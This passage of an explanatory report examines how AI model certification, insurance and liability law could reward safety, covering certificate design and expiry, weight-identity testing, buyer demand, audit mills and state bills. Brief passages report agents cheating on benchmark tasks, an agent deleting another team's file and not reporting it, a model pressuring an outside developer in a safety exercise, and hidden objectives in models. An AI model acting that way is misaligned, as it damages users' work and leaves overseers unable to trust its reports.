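The certifier could instead state that it carried out a particular inspection. This is the easiest claim to prove, because another auditor can check the records. A Common Criteria certificate similarly means that a laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against a stated list. But if the developer gets the certificate for completing the inspection, whatever the inspectors find, the certificate gives it no incentive to fix faults in the model. The claim rewards safety only if the certifier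 also publishes its findings or withholds the certificate when they are bad.

Customers would probably most want the third claim, that the model is safe, but no certifier could support it. Current inspections can't rule out faults that nobody thought to look for, and a model's safety also depends on what the customer uses it for. Common Criteria certification doesn't guarantee that a product has no flaws, either. Patel notes that buyers nonetheless tend to read too much into a certificate, because "certified" covers both requirements the laboratory tested thoroughly and others it could barely test.

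The first claim is the most useful, provided the certifier adds the details of the second. The certifier should also say when a developer denied it access. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes four ratings, the lowest being "inadequate access". A system that the assessors could not examine properly ranks below one that they examined and found substandard, and the weakest stage of a system's development or use sets its overall rating. A developer therefore gains nothing by hiding the worst part. If certification is voluntary, however, the developer could still withdraw its application unnoticed before the rating appeared, unless the certifier published every application.

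### When a certificate should expire

Common Criteria certificates can last for years. A German certificate issued in 2025 at EAL6 is valid until July 2030, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*. The certificate covers one version of the product, so when a security update is released, the customer must either install it and run a version the certificate doesn't cover, or keep the certified version with a known flaw.

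Janovsky and colleagues found that 59% of the flaws they linked to certified products became public after certification. Vendors can add small changes to an existing certificate, but this has sometimes taken a long time. One product was certified with three publicly known flaws, which its vendor took another three years to fix. Another vendor kept a vulnerable feature and told customers to leave it switched off.

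Repeated evaluations can still miss an old flaw. The EUCLEAK vulnerability, in a cryptographic library from the chipmaker Infineon, went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level evaluations. Some affected products later had to be recertified with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

AI models change more often than chips. Any further training alters the weights, and a probe built for the old activations may give wrong results on the new ones. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends comparing a model's safety before and after fine-tuning, which is additional training for a particular task. If a customer fine-tunes a certified model, the certificate shouldn't cover the new version until somebody has made that comparison. The developer can also change how a model behaves without changing the weights,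 by giving it new instructions, new tools or a weaker filter.

Brundage and colleagues propose a live certificate, which lists the conditions it depends on and is downgraded or flagged for review when one of them changes. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new inspection. If an inspection costs $400,000 and the developer updates the model every two months, inspecting every version costs $2.4 million a year. If only one update a year is considered large enough to require inspection, the cost falls to $400,000, but customers may spend months using a version that no inspector has examined.

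Strict expiry could also discourage repairs. A developer that fixed a fault in its certified model would lose the certificate, so it might postpone the fix until the next scheduled inspection. The certifier could keep the certificate valid for a short period after an urgent safety fix, as long as the developer reported the fix immediately and the public listing showed that the new version was awaiting inspection.

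### Proving that customers get the inspected model

Customers who reach a model over the internet can't see which weights produce their answers, so a provider could show the certifier one model and serve another, perhaps a cheaper one.

Researchers have found signs of this, mostly where one company serves another company's model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the original weights. *KBF* (2026) tested 28 services that resell access to models and found that seven gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised. A deviation can have an innocent cause, such as a different technical setup.

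*Forty Questions* (2026) had better results. It identifies models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a fruit", since each model tends to repeat certain unusual answers. Of the 96 services tested, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. One had substituted a different model, one was probably running the right model with different reasoning settings, and two remained unexplained.

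These tests need no access to the weights, so a customer could run them at any time. But *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider might recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Test questions that look like ordinary ones make this harder.

*CertClaim* (2026) points out a problem that matters more for certification. Tests that compare a service with one reference setup can flag an honest change of settings as a substitution, while tests that look for the closest known model can identify a modified copy as the original. A fine-tuned copy of a certified model might therefore pass the identity test even if the fine-tuning had introduced a fault.

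For stronger proof, the certifier could record a digital fingerprint of the weights during the inspection, a short code that changes if anybody alters them. The provider would then have to prove that the model answering customers has the same fingerprint. Brundage and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could confirm the match without revealing the weights, but these currently take too much computing power to use at scale. Until that changes, a certifier could combine surprise identity tests with inspections of the provider's servers, though customers would still have to trust the provider between visits.

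## Which buyers would pay more for a certified model

The earlier examples assumed that a sound model was worth an extra $100 to every customer, but in practice the value varies between customers. A buyer has reason to pay more for a certified model if the fault would hurt that buyer, the buyer knows what the mark means, and another supplier is available. Shoppers on eBay met all three conditions. A bad seller cost them their own money, the badge appeared in the search results, and they could easily buy from someone else. Few buyers of AI models meet all three.

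### What consumers say and what they pay

People who use a chatbot bear some of the harm it can do, such as when it gives them bad medical advice or leaks their data. But they have no personal reason to pay for a safeguard that stops other people from misusing the chatbot.

Many potential buyers distrust AI companies. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the American public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. This distrust could create demand for an independent label. In an early study, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski asked 302 people in Switzerland to rate their trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them from 0 to 100, before and after seeing a "Digital Trust Label". For high-stakes uses such as hiring and medical diagnosis, average trust rose from 49 to 58 and willingness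 from 53 to 61. The increases were smaller for low-stakes uses such as route planning. Of all participants, 81% said they would prefer an AI with a label.

Asking the same people before and after makes the label's purpose fairly obvious, which may have exaggerated its effect. Nobody had to pay for the label. In interviews with 12 other people, only two understood "fair user interaction", one of the label's four criteria, as its designers intended. A certificate that reported the results of a deception probe would be much harder to understand. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) worried that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

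A label had much less effect when people had to name a sum of money. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to let an AI adviser invest some of it. People whose adviser came with no assurance invested €51,700 on average, compared with €54,500 for those whose adviser had a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars, and €56,000 for those whose adviser came with a mathematical proof of correct behaviour. These differences could easily be due to chance, and trust was no higher with the certificate or the proof. The certificate's description included a warning that it did not ensure the adviser worked correctly, which may have weakened its effect.

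Participants then learned whether their imaginary investment had gained or lost money. The result changed their trust a great deal, although they also read that the market was partly responsible. If customers judge an AI system mainly by how things turn out for them, a hidden fault won't affect their opinion until it does damage.

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with small amounts of real money. The 610 participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins or let an AI personalise it, which raised its value to 35. Personalisation required sharing data, and a leak would cost 30 coins. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. They then bid for a label guaranteeing that the AI system in the next round would not leak. A computer drew a random price, and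 anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than the label was worth to them.

The label was worth at most 15 coins (30 cents), the difference between the two baskets. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average and people who had avoided it bid 13.6, so many were willing to pay the full value of certainty or more. But a comparison group that faced a random surcharge instead of a leak bid about as much to avoid it. This suggests that most participants wanted to avoid losing money and cared less about privacy itself. The label also completely removed a risk that fell on the bidder, whereas a certificate for an AI model would only reduce a risk, some of which falls on other people.

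Bids rose by about three coins among people who learned that their data had leaked. Demand for a certification mark may therefore be strongest just after something has gone wrong.

A mark might also bring in customers without letting the developer charge more. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something each month, but among those willing to pay, greater trust was not associated with a higher amount. This resembles eBay, where sellers who gained the badge sold more at the same price. The survey's median amounts were small, at $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 for help with personal finance and $2 for emotional support. Still, an extra 50 cents a month from a million subscribers would bring in $6 million a year, which would easily cover a short inspection, though perhaps not the work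 of removing a fault.

Warnings have had modest effects too. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI that agreed with them too readily. A label disclosing this made people slightly less trusting and less likely to say they would return, by 0.15 standard deviations. It had limited effect on how much the AI's advice swayed them. Disclosing only that the system was an AI made no detectable difference.

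### The AI certificates companies already buy

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model has more reason to care about faults. If the model leaks data or deletes files, the company may lose customers. It often has security staff who can read an audit report, and it can switch to another model, although it must then retest its product. Such companies already ask suppliers for certificates, two of which deal specifically with AI.

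ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Like ISO 14001, it doesn't set requirements for results, so a company could meet it and still release a model with a hidden fault. Accredited certification is fairly new. ANAB, an American body that accredits certifiers, granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

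AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as changing records or issuing refunds. A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 requirements in six areas, including security and reliability, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. An outside auditor collects evidence every year, and AIUC tests the agent every quarter. The tests check for invented answers, unsafe use of tools and vulnerability to attack, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which sells a customer service agent and holds the certificate.

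AIUC writes the rules, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents, and these roles could conflict. Its founders say the insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. Vendors choose their own auditors. They also decide what to submit, because the framework does not define "agent".

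| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | How an organisation manages AI | The behaviour of an agent and the controls around it |
| Who accredits the auditors | Independent accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Does the certifier test behaviour? | No | Yes, every quarter |
| Does it require inspection of weights and activations? | No | No |

Many vendors of AI agents rent their models from another developer, so they can't give an auditor access to the weights. The developer would have to provide a certificate of internal inspection, which the vendor could show to customers alongside its own AIUC-1 certificate.

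There seems to be no study of whether companies with an AIUC-1 or ISO certificate sell more or have fewer incidents. Fin notes that certified companies can use the AIUC-1 badge in sales material, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists certified companies in a public registry. Sellers evidently expect buyers to care about certification, but that doesn't prove that buyers do. The costs are also hard to compare with any benefit, because neither certificate seems to have a standard published price, and the cost of an ISO audit depends largely on the size of the organisation.

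### Security reports that few customers read

The same corporate buyers have relied for years on SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines a vendor's security and other controls. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* explains that compliance with standards such as SOC 2 can determine whether a vendor wins a contract with a government or a large company. A certifier of AI models would hope for similar demand.

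Delve, a startup founded in 2023, promised to cut the time needed to get such reports from weeks or months to days. In January 2026 it said it had more than 1,000 customers. In *Delve*, the anonymous writer deepdelver accused the company of producing audit reports itself and using firms that approved them without proper checks. *Fraudulent GRC Allegations* (Shnider, 2026) says the alleged problems include notes of board meetings that never happened and identical risk assessments in nearly 500 reports. Shnider works for Coalfire, which sells security assessments and so benefits when buyers distrust cheap ones. The accusations are not findings of a court or regulator.

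The concern extends beyond Delve. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, warns company boards about "SOC audit mills" that sell cheap, easy approval. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* warns that an auditor may not be independent if it does business with the company that supplies its client's SOC 2 software.

A customer who asks only whether a report exists gives vendors little reason to buy a careful audit. Suppose a careful audit costs $60,000, a careless one costs $10,000, and either would satisfy the customer on a contract worth $200,000 to the vendor. The vendor saves $50,000 by choosing the careless auditor. The customer's purchasing staff may not object, since even an inaccurate report on file can protect them from blame. But IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that companies that rely on flawed certifications may face liability, which gives them a reason to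 read the reports.

Careless work would be even harder to spot in an internal inspection, because few managers can tell whether an inspector chose a sensible threshold for a probe, while most can ask whether a board meeting took place. Zeltser advises companies to ask which agent, tools and model versions an AIUC-1 audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. A company buying an AI model could similarly ask for the inspector's detection rate on models with deliberately planted faults.

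### Banks, hospitals and governments

A bank that uses a model to assess loan applications may have to justify its decisions to a regulator, so it has to check the model with or without a certificate. If these checks cost $300,000 and a certificate could replace a third of the work, the certificate would save the bank $100,000. If 50 banks used the same model, one inspection could save them $5 million in total. Bank staff wouldn't need to know much about activations, but the regulator would have to accept the certificate. Otherwise, each bank would still have to do all the work.

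Hospitals could save money in the same way, although patients would suffer most of the harm from a bad model. Banks and hospitals may be slow to change suppliers, since they would have to repeat their checks on the new model. A developer that lost its certificate might therefore keep many of these customers for months, which would weaken the penalty for losing it.

Governments can create demand by refusing to buy uncertified models. Federal purchasing rules helped make the ENERGY STAR label valuable, and cloud companies normally need a security authorisation called FedRAMP before US federal agencies will use their services. If a developer expects $20 million in profit from a government contract and has a one-in-four chance of winning it, being allowed to bid is worth $5 million, far more than the cost of a short inspection. A large private customer could impose the same condition, as Ford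 did with ISO 14001. But no government seems to require an inspection of a model's weights and activations before a developer can bid.

A rule that the government buy only certified models would increase the reward for a false pass. If the government accepted any certificate, developers could look for the most lenient certifier, as makers of medical implants could in Europe. To prevent this, the government would have to name the certifiers it accepted and keep testing them. Officials might also waive the rule when the only model that could do the job was uncertified. If developers expected such waivers, the rule would give them little reason to get their models certified.

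### Whether safer models sell better

Buyers can already compare models on some safety properties without a certificate. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

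Buyers have good reason to respond to these scores, because the scores are free and this kind of cheating hurts buyers directly. If buyers ignore the scores, they are unlikely to pay more for protection against a hidden fault that mostly harms other people.

Nobody yet knows whether the scores will affect market share. The tracker is only days old, and there seems to be no study linking earlier safety scores to sales. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places on the cheating test, but even if those companies now gain customers, the reason could be better performance or lower prices. It would be more informative to check whether models whose scores surprised buyers gained or lost customers in the following weeks, before any new releases or price changes.

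The rankings are also very uncertain because they rest on only 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, which is compatible with a true rate from 1.2% to 7.8%. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material an agent reads, so the safest choice depends on which risk worries the buyer. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to developers.

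Even a careful buyer might pay little for a lower cheating rate. Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a month, 1% of which tempt it to cheat as strongly as Gray Swan's scenarios do, and each time it cheats, the repair costs $50. Switching from a model that cheats on 62.8% of those tempting tasks to one that cheats on 0.8% would save $3,100 a month, or 31 cents per task assigned. Switching from a rate of 4.1% to 0.8% would save only $165 a month, or less than 2 cents per task. A small difference in price or performance could outweigh the smaller saving.

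Free safety scores also limit what buyers would pay for a certificate of internal inspection, because the certificate adds value only if it gives them information about faults that the public tests miss.

### When a rival has the better model

A certificate would be easiest to sell if buyers could choose between a certified model and an otherwise identical uncertified one. But few companies build frontier models, and those models differ in much more than safety.

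Suppose two developers have the same costs, and all customers agree on what each model is worth. Certification makes a model worth $3.40 more to each customer, as in the earlier example where 5% of models had a fault. If the models are otherwise equal and only one is certified, its developer can charge $3.40 more. Now suppose one model is more capable, and worth $10 more without certification. If only its developer gets the certificate, it can charge $13.40 more than its rival. If only the weaker developer gets it, its model is still worth $6.60 less. The stronger developer can cut its price a little and keep every customer, so the weaker developer earns nothing from its certificate.

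Customers value models differently, so the developer with the less capable but certified model would win some of them, mainly those that would lose a lot of money from a fault. The certificate in this example lowers the chance of a fault from 5% to about 1.6%. A company that gave up $100,000 worth of capability by using the certified model would therefore choose it only if a fault would cost more than about $3 million.

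The developer with the best model can earn the most from a certificate, but it may also lose the most by waiting for one. If an inspection delays a release by two months, the leader loses two months of sales when its model has the biggest advantage. Inspecting the model after release would avoid the delay, but customers would be using an uninspected model until the inspection was finished.

If all the leading developers had certificates, a customer who needed a top model couldn't use certification to choose between them, and no developer could charge extra for it. Each would still have a reason to keep its certificate, because it could lose customers to the others without one.

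## When the harm falls on people who are not customers

A customer who pays extra for a certified model is buying protection from losses the customer would otherwise bear. Suppose a hidden flaw costs the customer 1 and other people 20, and repairing it costs the developer 5. The repair would prevent losses of 21, but even a customer who fully understood the flaw and trusted the certificate would pay only 1 extra for a model without it. The developer would lose 4 by making the repair, however accurate the inspection was.

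The repair becomes profitable if the developer has to compensate enough of the other victims. If they recover a share *p* of their losses, the repair pays when

1 + 20*p* > 5

so they need to recover more than a fifth. Compulsory liability insurance could raise the amount a developer expects to pay for harming outsiders. Several recent bills and laws would reward certification by lowering it.

### Users, bystanders and catastrophes

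If an agent deletes its user's files, the user bears the loss and has a reason to pay for a safer agent. A business also bears some of the cost of the harm its AI does to others. A clinic whose chatbot gives patients bad advice may have to pay damages, so it should count those damages when it decides what a certificate is worth.

Cyberattacks are different because the victims may have no connection with the model's developer or its customer. The software developer whom Claude Mythos 5 pressured during AISI's exercise had nothing to do with the test. When a criminal uses a model to attack a company, the criminal is the customer and would pay more for a model without safeguards.

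The largest losses could be more than a developer could pay. Connecticut's 2026 AI legislation defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or commits a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

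### Putting an insurer's money at risk

Several proposals would have governments license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI developers. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their IVO, as bond issuers do with credit rating agencies, and would look for a lenient one. A government could revoke the licences of lenient IVOs, but it would need enough expertise to check their assessments. Governments' lack of that expertise was the main reason for using private verifiers.

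Weil would make developers carry liability insurance instead. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay. Insurers would assess developers using their own specialists or an independent firm. The developer would still pay for the inspection through its premiums, but the inspector would work for a company that loses money if the inspection misses something.

Compulsory cover also deals with a developer that could not pay for all the harm it might do. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion, and each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its model causes $100 billion in damage. The average damage is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it has. Its own expected loss is therefore $20 million a year, so it would not spend $50 million a year to remove the risk. An insurer that had to cover the full $100 billion would charge at least $100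 million a year. If the developer removed the risk and proved it to the insurer, it could save at least $50 million a year after paying for the removal.

A certificate of internal inspection could be part of that proof. In the earlier example, a pass that lowered the chance of a hidden fault from 5% to 1.6% was worth only $3.40 to a customer. If the fault would cause $1 billion in insurance claims, the same pass would lower the insurer's expected cost by about $34 million, and the developer could ask for much of that as a discount. But the insurer would have to trust the inspection's detection rate, which for now would come mostly from tests on models with planted faults.

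Compulsory insurance would also help inspectors get access to model weights. A developer can avoid giving a certifier access by not applying for a voluntary mark. If the law required insurance, a developer that refused every insurer's inspectors might be unable to get cover, and then could not operate legally.

The closest existing arrangement is in car insurance. Insurers fund the crash-test institute IIHS, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians have no say in which cars other people buy, but nearly every American state requires car owners to insure against harming others, so insurers gain when cars hit fewer people.

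### Who paid for Underwriters Laboratories

Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as proof that private certification works. The fire insurers that backed its founding needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to those insurers.

Manufacturers now pay UL, and Weil argues that this can work because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it would hurt. They want a mark they can trust, so manufacturers have a reason to pay for serious tests. Buyers of AI models have less reason to care whether a mark can be trusted, because much of the harm would fall on others, so an IVO might not stay reliable if sellers paid it.

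This is plausible, but UL's history doesn't prove it. Weil gives no figures for how often UL approved dangerous products before and after manufacturers began to pay, so we can't tell how much the source of the money mattered. A burned-out appliance may also leave evidence for investigators, so a careless approval has a fair chance of being discovered. And fires can spread to a neighbour's house, so the buyer isn't the only person at risk from a bad toaster. UL's record is probably better evidence that certification paid for by sellers can work when failures are visible than that it works only when buyers are the victims.

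Insurers' involvement doesn't guarantee good inspections either. Weil notes that insurers built the inspection systems for boilers and long required aircraft to be airworthy and pilots to be qualified. But he adds that they do this well only when cover is compulsory, they have enough capital to pay claims, and their policies leave the insured company with part of the loss.

### Losses that insurers cannot price or pay

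Weil concedes that private insurance cannot cover the largest risks. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. By comparison, the federal programme that shares the cost of terrorist attacks with insurers limits total payouts to $100 billion a year. An insurer facing a loss that would bankrupt it many times over has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so its premium would not reflect the full risk.

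Rare losses cause a similar problem even when the insurer could pay them. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a major accident, it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. An insurer that charged half the proper premium would probably win customers and report good profits for a decade. Weil expects competition to correct prices for reasonably likely harms, because insurers that undercharge soon lose money on claims. For extreme risks, he proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones and keeping some direct government oversight.

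He also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the cost when any one of them causes a catastrophe, much as American nuclear operators do for an accident at any reactor. Each developer would then have a reason to watch its rivals. After a near miss, courts could impose punitive damages large enough to reflect the catastrophe that nearly happened.

Weil considers the lack of past claims a less serious obstacle. Insurers covered satellite launches without a history of losses, and they began insuring commercial nuclear reactors in the 1950s, when the industry was too new to have one. These examples show that insurers will sell cover without a loss history, but not that they priced the risk well, which matters more if the premium is supposed to reward safety. Weil answers that insurers can charge extra for uncertainty, so a developer could lower its premium by making its models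 easier to evaluate.

He expects policies to last a year and cover the whole developer. A new frontier training run, a release of model weights or unexpected capabilities would prompt a new assessment, but minor updates would not. This would save some of the cost of certifying each version separately, though a small update could still introduce a fault.

Weil argues that insuring ordinary losses would also reduce the chance of a catastrophe, because the same precautions help with both. He lists security against model theft, containment during tests and monitoring of agents, and says the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach of July 2026 involved weakened safeguards and failed containment. His argument seems right for those precautions, but it is less convincing for a hidden objective that would affect a model's behaviour only in extreme circumstances. Such an objective might never lead to an ordinary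 claim, so an insurer would have little reason to pay to search the model's internals for it.

### What insurers sell and exclude in 2026

Many businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage someone else's property. Older policies often didn't mention AI, which left it unclear whether they covered harm from AI systems. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now addressing this harm explicitly, sometimes by covering it but more often by excluding it.

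In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording much of the insurance industry uses, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) arising from generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). The wording defines generative AI as any model trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code (Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*), which would include every language model.

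An attorney quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) has seen more and more insurers file to use these exclusions. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) reports that another insurer, Berkley, wrote its own exclusion and labelled it "absolute". Jones Day, which advises policyholders, adds that cyber or property insurance may still pay for some business interruptions involving AI.

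Businesses can also buy insurance written for AI. Weil reports that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, that underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors, and that some cyber policies now include security failures caused by AI. AIUC also offers insurance for certified agents.

Most of these products cover poor model performance or a breach of the customer's own systems. The new exclusion removes bodily injury and damage to other people's property from general liability policies. So insurers are withdrawing coverage for some of the harm to outsiders that Weil wants them to insure. He expected something like this for the biggest risks, since a developer has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay anyway. He therefore wants the law to require developers to carry insurance.

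The exclusions could still increase demand for certified models. If a company's insurer pays for any injury its AI causes, the company has little reason to care how safe the model is, unless its premium depends on the model. Once the policy excludes AI, the company has to pay the damages itself. An insurer could also drop the exclusion for customers that use a certified model. If that saved 1,000 business customers $5,000 a year each in separate insurance, the certificate would be worth up to $5 million a year to the developer, even if none of the customers understood the inspection.

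### Legal protection for certified developers

Lawmakers can also reward certification by making it a defence against lawsuits. The first version of California's SB 813, in 2025, was especially generous. Certification of a model by a private body approved by the state's attorney general would have been a complete defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts it on the road anyway. If one of its cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

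In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. Legislators later removed the presumption too, according to the successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed, but the governor signed a much weaker version on September 9.

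The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The clause doesn't mention the audit's result, so a developer could cite an audit that found serious problems, although the victim's lawyers would presumably ask what it found.

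Connecticut's legislature approved a pilot programme the same year. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, each of which proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. A developer can use its verification as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage, but only for the kinds of harm the verification covered. It loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. Verification has no effect in cases the state brings. These details come from the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis of SB 5. A later bill replaced that part of SB 5 with "substantially similar provisions" (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

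| Rule | Effect when a private party sues | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| California, original bill (March 2025) | Complete defence | Not for intentional misconduct |
| California, amendment agreed in April 2025 | Presumption that the developer took due care | The victim can rebut it; protects only developers |
| California, law signed in September 2026 | The audit is relevant but doesn't decide the case | The audit must follow an identified standard |
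| Connecticut pilot (2026) | The developer can use verification as evidence | Only for harms it covered; not for reckless or dishonest developers |

Neither programme can yet show whether developers want this kind of help. California's agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires researchers at the University of Connecticut to report on the pilot by the end of January 2029, and they may consider how many companies took part.

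California's IVOs may accept payment at market rates from the developers they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents a developer from paying only for a pass. But a developer that dislikes the result can still hire a different IVO next year. New York's emissions testers faced the same pressure.

### Earning the certificate instead of reducing harm

Legal protection for certified developers encourages them to get certified, but it can also remove a reason to be careful. Weil argues that a developer facing liability will reduce risk in any way that is worth the cost, while one with legal protection will do only what is required to qualify for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "check-the-box" approach to safety and of certifiers lowering their standards to attract clients.

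Suppose a model has two hidden flaws, and the certifier tests for only one of them. Each flaw would cost outsiders 20, and the developer could repair it for 5. If courts make the developer pay half of outsiders' losses, each repair saves it 10 in damages, so it repairs both. If certification brings complete immunity, the developer repairs only the flaw the certifier tests for. It saves 5 and exposes outsiders to a loss of 20, so they are worse off than if the certificate didn't exist.

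A weaker legal effect does less damage. If certification lowered the share that victims recovered from 50% to 40%, the untested flaw would still cost the developer 8, and the developer would make the repair. It would skip the repair only if the share fell below 25%. Where victims already struggle to prove that an AI system caused their loss, even modest legal protection could push the share below that level.

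Connecticut's rule handles this example better than California's original bill would have, because a certificate that covers one kind of harm doesn't protect the developer against claims for another. The developer still has a reason to fix the second flaw, unless both flaws cause the same kind of harm.

But weak protection also gives developers less reason to seek an audit. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group that opposed the original bill, pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company followed industry standards. A rule stating only that an audit is relevant may therefore add little. Even so, it could matter to a large developer. A developer that expects to pay $100 million a year in damages would save $5 million if an audit reduced them by 5%, which is several times the cost of a short inspection. With the same reduction, a developer that expects to pay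 $1 million would save only $50,000, which wouldn't cover the inspection.

### The case for voluntary verification

Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, sees legal help as a fair exchange for meeting a higher standard. In its model, the government sets safety goals, competing IVOs check whether AI systems meet them, and companies take part to gain "a trusted signal" and more legal certainty (Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*). Fathom calls Connecticut's evidence rule "a meaningful market incentive" to volunteer. A one-page summary, *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, adds that models which fell below the standard would lose their certificates and IVOs that lost their independence would lose their licences, and it predicts a "race to the top".

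These safeguards answer part of the objection. An IVO that might lose its licence has a reason not to be lenient, and Connecticut can withdraw its approval if a verified model causes a harm that exposes a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. But the state has to notice the weakness, so Weil's point about expertise applies here too. If the harm comes from a rare hidden fault, the IVO may also have collected fees for years before the harm occurs.

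Fathom has an interest in the outcome. It told California legislators in 2025 that only a handful of organisations would qualify as certifiers and that it was one of them. It says philanthropists fund it and it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

For catastrophes, legal protection is a poor reward however lawmakers design it. The developer worth $20 billion in the earlier example could lose no more than that, even if its model did $100 billion in damage. Complete legal protection would save it an average of only $20 million a year, although the risk costs society an average of $100 million a year. The larger the disaster, the less a voluntary scheme offers developers relative to the harm.

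This is a good argument for making inspection compulsory for catastrophic risks, even if it stays voluntary for ordinary accidents. Some lawmakers have moved in that direction. Illinois's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would require yearly outside audits of the largest developers' plans for catastrophic risks, and the federal FRONTIER Act would make such developers hire licensed IVOs. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that Amodei now wants compulsory outside testing of models above a certain size for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. A developer would then lose all the revenue from an unsafe model, whether or not customers cared about the people it might harm.

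## Who inspects AI models now and on what terms

Few outside organisations have worked inside a frontier AI company, which limits who can carry out the inspections that insurers, governments and buyers would rely on. One of them is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally.

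In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These embedded assessors get an agreed amount of access, and most will publish reports. None of them grants a certificate that customers could look for when choosing a model. But the agreements show how much access developers will give voluntarily.

### METR's team at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to a staff member's. They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to leave out some sensitive information.

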